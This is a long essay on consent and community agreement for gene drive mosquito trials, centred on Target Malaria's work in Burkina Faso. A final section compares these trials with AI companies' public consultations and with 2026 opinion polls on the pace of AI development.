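A gene drive can pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread even if it doesn't benefit the animals that carry it. Target Malaria is developing a drive that would damage mosquitoes' ability to reproduce, in the hope that too few would remain to keep spreading malaria.

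An edit in a human family tends to become rarer over the generations, until perhaps one descendant in 1,024 carries it, whereas a gene drive becomes more common. Suppose 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population carry a drive that every carrier passes to all its offspring. If the mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does not harm them, it will be in 47 percent of the copies after six generations and more than 99 percent after nine, which can happen within a year. An ordinary genetic change that neither harmed nor helped the mosquitoes would still be at about 1 percent. Real drives would spread more slowly, because they harm fertility and mosquitoes may evolve resistance.

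A villager can refuse a bed net or keep insecticide sprayers out of her house, but she cannot refuse gene drive mosquitoes released in her area. Supporters regard this as one of the technology's merits because a drive would protect everyone in the area, including families too poor or remote to get other help, without anyone having to change their habits. The mosquitoes would reach people whether or not they agreed, so researchers cannot provide this equal protection and also let individuals opt out.

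Neighbours cannot opt out either. Charles Mugoya, who leads Target Malaria's regulatory work in Uganda, said that gene drive mosquitoes "will not be confined to one region because they move" (The Star, *Create legal path for gene drive mosquitoes, experts say*, 2025). If one village agreed to a release, the mosquitoes would in time reach villages that nobody had asked, and perhaps other countries.

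### Whom researchers have to ask

*Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* (Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues, 2017) disputes the view that researchers need the consent of everyone the mosquitoes could reach. It starts from the idea that consent authorises acts that would otherwise violate someone's rights, and notes that researchers do not aim a mosquito release at anyone in particular.

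They rely on an existing definition of a research subject. On that definition, a person is a subject if a researcher does one of the following:

- intervenes on her directly, for instance by giving her a drug or taking her blood
- deliberately changes her surroundings in a way that directly affects her
- talks to her in order to collect data
- obtains private information that identifies her

Kolopack and colleagues think a mosquito release does neither of the first two things to the people who live nearby, because most trials will use males, which do not bite and which work by competing with wild males for mates. They conclude that researchers may need individual consent when they collect blood or other clinical data, when they ask people to complete surveys, and when they enter a home or garden and record its exact location, since this identifies the household. An ethics committee can often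 relax the requirement even in these cases.

The World Health Organization (WHO) reasoned in much the same way in its 2014 guidance, which *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* (Jerome Singh, 2019) quotes at length. WHO set out three levels of permission: individual consent where it applies, "community authorization", and government approval. It stated that "simply living in the vicinity" of a release is not enough to require a person's consent. WHO kept this approach in the second edition, *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021).

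The reasoning is persuasive for sterile males, which leave no offspring, but weaker for a gene drive, which works only through descendants, some of them females that bite. Researchers would also be deliberately changing people's surroundings to change their health. Kolopack and colleagues could reply that the effect is still indirect, since it depends on mosquitoes mating with one another. But a person who gets fewer bites, or who is bitten by a modified mosquito, may not think the indirectness matters.

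International guidelines for health research also let an ethics committee waive consent if the research would otherwise be impracticable, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. Jerome Singh thinks these guidelines suit mosquito trials badly because they were written with clinical trials in mind. The waiver would also be hard to apply to a gene drive, since a committee cannot honestly certify that the risk is minimal if nobody can list the possible harms.

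It is sometimes possible to ask people one by one. Kolopack and colleagues mention earlier trials of biologically modified mosquitoes in which regulators insisted on consent from each household. Even then, one person speaks for a family, a practice that Jerome Singh traces to the *paterfamilias*, the Roman father who ruled his extended household.

Kolopack and colleagues think that requiring consent from everyone near a release would stop important research without an ethical reason. They still give individual consent a "narrow role" and call the question of fair and legitimate authorisation critically important. They show who is not a research subject, but leave open who can agree to a release on a community's behalf.

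In November 2016, Monroe County, Florida, voted on a trial of modified mosquitoes, without a gene drive, that was meant to prevent the spread of Zika virus. Some residents of Key Haven, the proposed site, had put up signs reading "No Consent". Key Haven voted against the trial but the county as a whole voted for it, and the mosquito control board put off its decision. Almost 170,000 people had also signed a petition against the trial. That was about twice the county's population, so most of them must have lived elsewhere. The ballot could not settle whether the consent that counted was that of Key Haven, the county or the petitioners.

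### The release at Bana

Target Malaria seeks "community agreement", a collective decision by a village or district, in place of each resident's consent. The project first used it for a release in Bana, a village in western Burkina Faso with about 130 family compounds and, at a 2014 census, about 759 people. Malaria killed about 14,000 people a year in Burkina Faso.

On 1 July 2019 the researchers released about 6,400 genetically modified, sterile male mosquitoes, together with about 8,500 of their unmodified siblings. The modified males carried no gene drive and could not reduce malaria. The researchers wanted to know how long such males survive and how far they fly, and to practise for later stages. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers sought the village's agreement.

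Outsiders questioned that procedure, so the project began reviewing it in 2020. The review led to Target Malaria's *Our community agreement model* (2023), which sets out 13 commitments for the next kind of mosquito, a fertile male that fathers almost only sons. Like the sterile ones, these mosquitoes have no gene drive, but they last longer and travel further. *Procedural legitimacy*, a 2024 paper in the Malaria Journal, gives the project's own account of the difficulties.

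### How a village reaches agreement

The project starts by settling who belongs to the community. It distinguishes "release" communities, which decide whether a release goes ahead, from "monitoring" communities outside the release area, which agree only to activities such as mosquito collection. Residents and researchers then draw the release community's boundary together. The boundary problem remains, because the researchers must first decide whom to invite to that discussion. According to *Procedural legitimacy*, the designers could not write a definition of "community" that would work everywhere, so they wrote a checklist of questions for local staff to ask residents.

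The village of Bana in Burkina Faso is an example of why "community" is hard to define. It consists of two settlements separated by 1.5 kilometres of river and forest (*Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal*). The Bobo founded the village and are its largest group. Mossi and Fulani families came later, and people still consider them outsiders no matter how long they have lived there.

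The project's own staff give residents the information. Roberts and Thizy treat this as a principle because they think it builds trust between researchers and residents over many meetings. In Bana the staff carried out 35 long interviews and ran 15 focus groups of eight to twelve people, mainly to learn how the village made decisions. They worked out a glossary with residents for ideas that had no local word, showed sets of 22 illustrated slides, and put on a play after people asked for other ways of learning about the release. They also trained 43 young villagers to collect mosquitoes, and these villagers passed on what they learned. This work took more than five years.

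Researchers can answer questions that nobody else in the area can, but they also want the community to agree. A villager who depends on them for every fact has no way of noticing what they leave out. In 2020 the project, the Kenya Medical Research Institute and the Pan African Mosquito Control Association held a workshop that discussed, among other questions, whether outsiders should help to inform people. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) is the workshop's report.

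Target Malaria checks what people have understood by asking them to explain the release in their own words. Before any decision, villagers were supposed to know that the mosquitoes were genetically modified and sterile, how the researchers would release and recapture them, and that the release would not protect the village from malaria. In September 2017, two Target Malaria employees, one from its global office and one from Mali, and an outside expert audited the preparations against 49 criteria. They found good understanding in Bana but less in Souroukoudingan, a second field site, and at regional and national level. The project gave people in those places more information before it asked Bana to decide.

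A survey four months before the release gives a more exact picture:

| What people in Bana knew or thought | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Believed that male mosquitoes transmit malaria | 78 percent | 10 percent |
| Knew what mosquito swarms have to do with mating | 3 percent | 30 percent |
| Could describe the release of males that would have no young | Not applicable | 76 of 126 people |
| Thought the modified males were not dangerous | Not applicable | 138 of 148 people |
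| Agreed with the research taking place in their village | Not applicable | 143 of 148 people |

The change in the first row is large and useful, since people who think male mosquitoes spread malaria have good reason to fear a release of males. But two in five people could not describe the protocol, and almost everybody agreed anyway. A village may not need to meet the standard of understanding that medicine sets for patients, since many voters do not meet it either. Even so, the villagers' 96 percent support is better evidence that they trusted the researchers than that each had weighed the proposal.

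The staff listed people who could speak for the village, checked the list with women, young people and minority groups, and presented it to a meeting of the whole community. In 2018 the chief, a councillor and two leading members of the village development council signed the agreement on the village's behalf, and a project employee also signed. Recording the decision had taken long discussion, because people in Bana value a person's word and the researchers needed written proof. Under the 2023 model, each community works with the project to choose how it will decide.

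Thizy and colleagues report that workshop participants rejected the term "consent" because people associate it with individual patients and their rights. They thought "agreement" suggested more negotiation than "acceptance". They defined "agreement" as permission for research to proceed on negotiated conditions, with "all relevant stakeholders having provided informed approval". Taken literally, this definition would bring back the individual veto, since a resident who opposes a release has not approved it.

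Five of the 148 people in the 2019 survey did not agree. The same share of the whole village would be about 26 people. Each household could still refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes in its rooms, but no individual could block the release. Pare Toe and colleagues say that residents never raised the question of individual freedom, and that in Bana a decision by representatives takes precedence over personal ones. Under the 2023 model, the project team keeps talking to opponents and asking whether the village's decision is still valid. Workshop participants hoped that people who had helped design the procedure would accept it even if they lost the argument.

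*Procedural legitimacy* notes that existing guidance does not say how many opponents are enough to stop a release, how to define a community, or how a decision should be reached. A fixed threshold for opposition could look arbitrary in a village that does not vote, but without one, the project team has to judge whether opposition is large enough to stop a release that the team wants.

Thizy and colleagues write that researchers will ask for a community's agreement many times over the years, and that the community can renegotiate the terms or end the agreement. This is a real safeguard with sterile males, because they soon die and leave almost nothing behind. A village that changed its mind about a gene drive could stop further releases, but the mosquitoes already released would go on breeding. The right to withdraw therefore gives the least protection against gene drives, the technology the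 model is meant to prepare for.

### The complaint about consent

The journalist Zahra Moloo visited the area twice before the release, first with two activists and then with a translator. She reported in Project Syndicate that people with political authority in the centre of Bana knew about the project and were hostile to her (Moloo, 2018). People on the outskirts, still within range of the mosquitoes, talked more freely but knew far less. Officials in nearby Nasso had met the researchers but were still worried. Several people wanted the release stopped until somebody had investigated the risks properly.

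Moloo concluded that the villagers had not given informed consent. She also took the project's preference for words like "engagement" and "acceptance" as a sign that its leaders had already decided to go ahead. Target Malaria answered that "it's not logistically possible to obtain consent from each and every person affected". Moloo replied that the large number of people the technology could affect makes consent necessary as well as hard to get.

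The uncertainty about effects makes her point stronger, but it doesn't follow that everybody must consent. A rule requiring everyone's consent would also stop communities from building flood barriers. Her evidence about who had heard what is more damaging. The project's survey covered every household, but project researchers asked the questions, and they mainly questioned the head, usually the oldest member of the family. Because the project had employed villagers' sons, some villagers may have hesitated to tell the researchers that they disliked the work. Moloo's interviews have the opposite weakness, since she chose whom to talk to and first arrived with campaigners. Uli Beisel and John Ganle, who study health in Africa, could not visit the villages, and in *The Release of Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (2019) they declined to judge the quality of the consultation. But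 they noted that the project's own videos showed only residents who supported it.

Moloo also argued that winds can carry mosquitoes for hundreds of miles, so researchers would need consent far beyond the release site. This is a weak objection to releasing 6,400 sterile males, but it would be a serious one to releasing gene drive mosquitoes. The villagers of Bana had agreed only to the sterile males. The project accepts this and promises to ask again at each stage.

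Pare Toe and colleagues replied to critics who said the researchers were using villagers as guinea pigs. They pointed out that these critics never mention the ethics committee that approved and observed the work, or the national biosafety agency's public consultation. They wrote that critics might not know about these bodies or might not trust them. They admitted that neither body published its findings before the release, so outsiders had no way to check. They were also sceptical about bringing in a "neutral third party", because people would have to trust that party too.

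This last point is true, but it does not support the present arrangement, in which the project designs the procedure, informs the villagers and audits itself. Workshop participants saw advantages in independent monitoring and one real drawback, that residents may feel outsiders do not trust them to judge for themselves. They left open who would pay. If the project paid, people could doubt the evaluator's independence, and the participants expected little money from anyone else.

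### The halt in Burkina Faso

Six years after Bana, the project had permission for a second release. Target Malaria (2025) gives the sequence:

- 11 July 2025: the National Biosafety Agency authorised the release of fertile males that father almost only sons.
- 15 July: the national environmental agency gave a favourable opinion. The health research ethics committee and the villages had also agreed.
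- 11 August: the researchers made one small release.
- 18 August: the authorities told them to suspend all their activities.
- 22 August: the research ministry announced that it had ended the project throughout the country.

The team had released about 16,000 mosquitoes at Souroukoudingan, according to *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025). The government sealed the laboratories and ordered the remaining samples destroyed, according to *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (APA News, 2025). Officials also sprayed insecticide in the village to kill the male mosquitoes.

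Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, notes that the ministry's announcement gave no reasons. But Kupferschmidt reports that the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research, after a campaign of disinformation. The Independent, a Ugandan magazine, describes false claims that the project was using mosquitoes to spread disease and sterilise people. Some of the opposition did not rest on false claims. A Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had criticised the release, and West African campaigners had argued for years that better sanitation was the right way to fight malaria.

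Beisel and Ganle describe how farmers in the same part of the country began growing a genetically modified cotton in 2008. By 2013 it had 70 percent of the market, but the quality of the cotton fell and the country stopped growing it in 2015. Farmers who remembered this could distrust another modified organism even if they believed none of the rumours.

Shortly before the release, Adama Gansane of Burkina Faso's public health institute told The Star that evidence of safety and efficacy would bring "social acceptance", though he also wanted communities involved early. Scientists in Britain once expected much the same result from better explanations. The permits in Burkina Faso rested on evidence, and they protected the project for about a month. GeneConvene Virtual Institute's *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* reports that Jonathan Kayondo, who leads the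 project's Ugandan team, was surprised that the approvals had not been enough.

### Whether the veto was consent at work

There is a good case that the system worked. The residents of Souroukoudingan could agree to a release in their village, but not on behalf of the rest of the country, and a fertile strain might spread beyond the village. If people have a say through their own state, the state must be free to refuse. The refusal also took effect at once, because the mosquitoes had no gene drive and officials could end the release by spraying the area. This is much closer to a patient's withdrawal of consent than most consultations about technology get.

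The ministry refused on behalf of villages that had agreed, so it is hard to call the halt the villages' own refusal. This weakens another possible defence of the halt, that the false rumours do not matter because doctors must still respect a patient's refusal when it rests on a mistake.

It is also doubtful that the decision to end the project came from the public. Soldiers under Captain Ibrahim Traoré have ruled Burkina Faso since 2022, and voters cannot remove them. The ministry that ended the project in August also supervises the biosafety agency that issued the permit in July, so the halt seems no better evidence of what the public wanted than the permit was. "Lack of public support" may have described opinion accurately, but the government had held no vote, and the villages that the project had asked were in favour.

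The halt was a real veto but not a public decision, and it exposed a gap in the project's method. Target Malaria had deliberately put most of its effort into the people nearest the release. Roberts and Thizy explain that a politically expedient project might have focused more on international and pan-African politics and regulation, while theirs chose the communities most likely to bear the risk. Pare Toe and colleagues report that the project reached the wider public later and less often, mainly through radio and newspapers. Putting the nearest communities first was ethically defensible, but it left the rest of the country to learn about the project largely from other people.

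The villagers lost little in direct health benefits, because the 2025 release could not have reduced malaria much. The same kind of veto over a working gene drive could lead to preventable deaths, because malaria kills so many people in the country. It would be just as troubling if a government wanted a gene drive and a village did not. Target Malaria's promise would then be the village's only protection, unless national law or an international rule supported it.

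### Free, prior and informed consent

The standard of "free, prior and informed consent" grew out of the rights of indigenous peoples, especially over land. A community must be able to decide without pressure, before the activity begins and with the relevant facts, and it may say no. In November 2018, at a meeting in Egypt, member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, applied the idea to gene drives.

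Campaigners had asked for a moratorium on releases, and more than a hundred scientists signed a letter against it. Moloo reports that Target Malaria employees sat in the official delegations of at least two African countries. The parties rejected the moratorium and instead called on governments to consider releasing gene drive organisms, even for experiments, only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures to manage the risks. A third condition concerned consent, and the draft that Beisel and Ganle quote refers to the consent, or "approval and involvement", of "potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities".

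Moloo described this as a requirement to obtain consent, but the decision's wording is looser. It applies "where appropriate" and in accordance with national circumstances and law, and it says consent should be "sought or obtained". A government that asked a community, was refused and went ahead could claim to have sought consent. The decision is also addressed to governments, and it did not cover the Bana release because the mosquitoes there had no gene drive.

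Workshop participants preferred "community agreement" to this standard because Target Malaria did not work in areas with recognised indigenous peoples and because they wanted a term that would suit everyone concerned. The first reason is weak, because the 2018 text also refers to local communities, and Bana is one in any ordinary sense of the term. Both approaches let a group refuse, but they differ in who guarantees the refusal. Indigenous peoples can sometimes hold a state to the standard in court, while a community agreement depends on a research project's promise, which the project could revise.

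The measures governments have added since then are more procedural than protective. In 2022 the Convention's members set up a process to monitor new developments in synthetic biology, the field that includes gene drives. At meetings in Colombia in 2024, countries considered voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive organisms under the Cartagena Protocol, the Convention's agreement on modified organisms. The protocol already commits its members to consult the public when deciding on modified organisms.

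The members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature are governments and conservation groups. In 2016 they asked it not to endorse gene drive research until it had assessed the effects. In October 2025, at a congress in Abu Dhabi, they adopted its first policy on synthetic biology and narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. None of these decisions requires a government to get a village's consent before a release.

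### No gene drive release so far

No researcher has released a gene drive mosquito in the wild. In April 2026, all of Target Malaria's gene drive studies were in closed laboratories in Europe and the United States, and none of its gene drive mosquitoes were in Africa, according to its *Unpacking how malaria innovation is researched* (2026). The project hoped to run field trials in an African country by 2030, according to its *Common questions about gene drive* (2026). A separate project in Tanzania has given local mosquitoes traits that block the malaria parasite, but only in a sealed laboratory. Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa* says more research is needed before any outdoor trial.

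No community agreement model for gene drives exists either. Target Malaria began writing one but set it aside for the time being. *Procedural legitimacy* explains that the project did not know how a trial would work, who its partners would be or what rules African governments would make for mosquitoes that cross borders. The paper leaves open what researchers would owe to communities in other countries, and suggests that WHO, the African Union and regional bodies start discussing this. The method used at Bana would also be hard to repeat on a large scale, because a team that spent five years in one village could not do the same in the hundreds that a gene drive might reach.

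Before a field release, researchers need to decide which communities to ask for agreement, and that depends on how far the mosquitoes would spread. Models can estimate the spread, but researchers can measure it only in a field release. They could ask people across the largest area that any reasonable model allows, but that area might include several countries, and the communities might disagree. Workshop participants recognised that they had no way to resolve such a dispute, but did not consider this urgent because trials on that scale were some way off.

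### What the villages could change

The three questions used to test the influence of the nanotechnology consultations apply here too. The last one, whether a decision differed from the plan, applies separately to the consultation and the technology, because a project can learn to consult people better without changing its technology.

| Who decided | Could they have said no? | Had a body with power promised to respond? | Did the way of consulting people change? | Did the technology or the plan change? |
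|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bana, 2018 to 2019 | Yes, on the project's promise | Yes, the project itself | Yes, the project added a play and gave nearby places more information | No |
| Villages at the 2025 field sites | Yes, on the same promise | Yes, the project itself | Yes, the project had revised its model after criticism of Bana | No |
| Government of Burkina Faso, 2025 | Yes, and it did | It had the power itself | No | Yes, the work ended in that country |

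On the first two questions, the villages did better than any of the British nanotechnology groups. They could refuse a specific act at a specific site, and the project had said in advance that a refusal would stop it. Bana agreed, so it is not known whether the project would have honored a refusal.

Residents changed only how the researchers talked to them. Target Malaria's partners, including the research institute in Burkina Faso, had decided early on to move from sterile male mosquitoes to fertile ones and then to a gene drive. Villagers could accept or refuse each step on their own land, but they did not help choose the sequence or the goal. The ministry, by contrast, changed the plan but not how people are consulted.

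It is reasonable to leave the design of a mosquito to biologists, but whether to fight malaria this way is a different sort of question, and specialists themselves have grounds for doubt. Beisel and Ganle recall an experiment at Garki in Nigeria between 1969 and 1976, in which spraying reduced mosquito numbers by 90 percent. Malaria parasites in people's blood did not fall nearly as much, and the mosquito population recovered within two years. A gene drive might do better because it would keep working without repeated spraying. Still, the campaigners fairly asked whether the money would do more good in clinics and sanitation, and that question was not on the form that the village's representatives signed. A resident of Bana who wanted better drainage could have refused the mosquitoes, but that would not have got her the drains.

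## What the public has been asked about AI, and what followed

Bana's representatives could refuse Target Malaria's release of mosquitoes but had no say in the project's aim. AI companies have consulted many more people than Target Malaria did but have given them less to decide. The four best-known exercises asked people how a product should behave or what they hoped AI would do for them. None asked whether companies should build more powerful systems, or how fast. Pollsters did ask about speed in 2026, and majorities of Americans said AI was moving too fast, but nobody had promised to act on the answer.

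### Rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a constitution, and a second model uses the constitution's principles to compare pairs of answers. Claude then learns to give the kind of answer that the second model rates higher. Whoever writes the constitution therefore has a good deal of influence over what millions of people read, and in 2023 Anthropic's staff wrote it.

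That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that experiments with public input on technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" CIP thought public input was crucial because AI would shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* is unusually frank about how the organisers turned the answers into a constitution.

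A survey company recruited a sample meant to match American adults in age, gender, income and region. The organisers then kept only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because others in trial runs had been confused and written off-topic statements. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but cannot reply to one another. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 each, so a typical participant voted on only a small share of the statements.

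CIP removed statements that it considered hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically infeasible, along with any about the product's capabilities rather than its values, which left 275. The Polis software had sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the organisers kept only statements with enough support in both. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the model that judges answers. Anthropic then trained two small models that were identical except that one used the public's constitution and the other used the company's.

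The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution put more weight on impartial information and on making AI accessible to disabled people. The models trained on them did equally well on tests of mathematics and language, and people who tried the models found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less stereotyping on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, especially on disability and physical appearance, though Anthropic calls the difference small.

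The participants cared about something that the staff had given less attention, which is some evidence for what Fiorino called the substantive reason for consulting lay people. But the method handled disagreement badly. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good before individual preferences, and others wanted it to put individual liberty before collective welfare. Each group could in effect veto the other's statement, so the public's constitution includes neither and gives no guidance on a question where the public's guidance would have been particularly useful.

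Participants also had no way to object to the chatbot itself. CIP removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records, and under the same rules it would probably have removed a statement that Anthropic should stop building AI.

Anthropic treated the exercise as research and kept using its own constitution for Claude, though in March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a few of the company's staff wrote it after consulting Claude and some outside experts, but not Claude's users. She does not report why the company left the public out.

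Anthropic reported practical difficulties with the 2023 experiment. The team found the training more complicated than expected and doubted they could have done it without the method's original developers. Turning ordinary statements into rules also took many subjective decisions. These difficulties are good reasons for the company to do the technical work itself, but they don't explain why the public could not help decide what the rules should achieve.

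### OpenAI, Meta and 80,508 interviews

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to develop ways of asking the public about rules for AI. The company said at the start that the results of the programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, would not bind it. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported. OpenAI later surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and in August 2025 it changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants.

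Meta, which owns Facebook, ran larger discussions called Community Forums with help from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met online in small groups to discuss harassment on the company's virtual reality platform. Forums in 2023 and 2024 each brought together more than 1,000 people to discuss generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and what companies should do with people's data. Participants heard one another's arguments, so their answers are better evidence of considered opinion than votes on Polis. Landemore takes the forums as proof that public deliberation can work on a large scale, but also describes them as "one-off pilots measuring sentiment".

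In the largest exercise, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that Claude asked participants what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether it could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Anthropic then used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

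Four in five interviewees said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted. Their most common worry was unreliable AI, mentioned by 27 percent, followed by jobs and the loss of human autonomy, at 22 percent each. About 15 percent raised governance problems, such as missing laws or weak democratic oversight, and 7 percent raised existential risk. A marketer in Australia asked, "How do you develop something responsibly when you have yet to understand its capabilities?"

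An interviewee could have added that Anthropic should slow down, but the interviewer did not ask about that. The interviewees were also an unusual group. Anthropic acknowledges that they were active users who already found AI worth using, and that the interview asked about hopes before fears. About 23,000 lived in North America and only about 2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, which has more than three times North America's population.

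Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans and found that the roughly 6 percent of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home were much less likely than others to want development slowed or stopped. A consultation confined to such users would therefore understate support for slowing down. In the whole sample, 27 percent put slowing development for safety among the three best ways to make AI benefit humanity. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts.

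The company concluded that the direction of AI "should not be set only by the companies building it". It has also proposed that governments should be able to block or recall dangerous AI systems, which would be a real transfer of power. But it announced that proposal before publishing the survey, so the survey is unlikely to have caused it.

The three questions about influence give these answers for the companies' exercises, with a further column for whether they raised the larger decision:

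| Exercise | Was whether or how fast to build on the agenda? | Could participants have said no? | Had the company promised to respond? | Did a decision differ from the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | No | They could reject rules, but not the chatbot | It trained a test model on the result | One principle reached Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | No | No, the teams were testing methods | No, OpenAI had said the results would not bind it | None is evident, though a later survey changed parts of the Model Spec |
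| Meta's Community Forums, 2022 to 2024 | No | They could criticise features, but no decision depended on them | None is evident | None is evident |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | No, though people could bring it up | No | It told them that it would use the answers for research | It planned a study of users' wellbeing, but no change in what it builds |

The organisers of Britain's nanotechnology consultations often had no power over the decisions being discussed. The AI companies did, and each could have promised in advance to follow the public's answer to a particular question, as Target Malaria promised the villages. A company can reasonably reply that 1,000 people from a survey panel have no authority to stop its work, and that a rival would carry on if it stopped. That would be a good reason to put the question to a legislature instead, but it does not make the existing consultations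 evidence that the public accepts the companies' plans.

### Polls on speed

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports on five national polls from 2026. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down or stop, ranged from 55 to 77 percent. The lowest and highest figures come from polls taken about a week apart. CBS News and YouGov asked what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, and 43 percent chose slowing down and 12 percent chose stopping. Quinnipiac University asked whether companies should slow down or stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping.

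The extra words gave people a reason for the delay and a condition for ending it. This probably explains much of the difference, although the polls also used different samples. Someone who wants companies to stop until they can show that a system is safe is setting a condition, as a patient might agree to an operation only after another scan.

Other pollsters asked who should decide, or what people thought of the future that companies are aiming at:

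| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an organisation founded by Alex Bores, September 2026 | 1,502 registered voters | Who should decide the future of AI, and its speed | Voters in both parties chose the public; half said AI was moving too fast |
| Bryson Gillette, end of September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58 percent opposed; 61 percent expected humans to keep little or no control |
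| Blue Rose Research, reported in November 2026 | Just over 2,000 adults | Pressing a button to stop AI from advancing | 58 percent would press it |

Bores, a New York politician, lost a race for Congress in which the AI industry targeted him. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, quotes him as saying that even the questions people ask about AI are "up for grabs". He is right, and whoever commissions a poll chooses some of those questions. According to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, voters thought the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide. If the pollster offered only those two choices, the result was predictable, and it does not show whether people would prefer a referendum, Congress or a regulator. AI also came last among 13 issues the voters said they cared about.

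*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, that gave people a definition of superintelligence before asking about it. The share who opposed building it was close to the share who expected humans to lose control of it. Many opponents may therefore have been objecting to the risk of losing control, which specialists disagree about, and some might change their minds if someone showed that control was possible.

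Blue Rose Research asked about the futures that AI companies present as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo 2026) reports that 65 percent of respondents reject a world without work and 20 percent welcome it. In the same results, 59 percent would not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45 percent want no superintelligent agents at all. Ruxandra Teslo argues that people are rejecting AI that has gone right. This matters for consent because people don't need a forecast to say whether they would want a future described to them. But the answers are not a verdict on AI in general. Teslo doubts that mass unemployment is inevitable, and someone who dislikes the idea of a world without work can still want AI to help cure cancer.

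Polls on particular measures show similar results. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Austin's *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow for safeguards. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the Associated Press found eight in ten Americans want humans to keep control of AI, and that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage it. Approval by a legislature would do little to settle the question for people who distrust both parties.

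### What an opinion poll can show

People answering a poll usually have a few seconds to think and know that nothing will happen as a result. Nobody has told them what harm a pause in AI development might do, such as delaying a treatment by three years, or how a government would enforce the pause in other countries. Informed consent requires disclosure and understanding, and an ordinary poll checks for neither. Polls can only broadly indicate how the public would judge particular proposals, according to the introduction to Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*.

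People's answers can also change a good deal once they have had time to think, as they did on the British jury on embryo editing. Nobody knows whether four days of evidence about AI would make Americans more worried about losing control or more impressed by the possible benefits.

Even so, polls are more useful as evidence of refusal than of consent. A patient's refusal can count even when it rests on a misunderstanding. By the same reasoning, majority opposition to superintelligence deserves some weight even if it is uninformed, whereas uninformed support would not authorise a company to build it. But a poll respondent, unlike the patient, hasn't formally refused anything.

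The polls undermine the claim that widespread use of AI shows public acceptance. Many Americans use these products, but most Americans still say that development is too fast.

### A consultation in three stages

Landemore thinks the public should decide much more than the companies have so far asked it. In Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, she and her co-authors had already argued for governing AI through people chosen by lot. She would still prefer meetings in person in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly, but she fears there is no longer time. Her 2026 proposal therefore starts with whatever is quickest:

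1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI and show where regions disagree.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and would correct the reasons that the models had given.
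3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which states break every day but which campaigners and governments still use to put pressure on one another. Her questions are broader than any the companies have asked, because the phrase "if anything" lets people answer that they want nothing from AI. They don't ask about speed, although someone could answer that companies should never build superintelligence.

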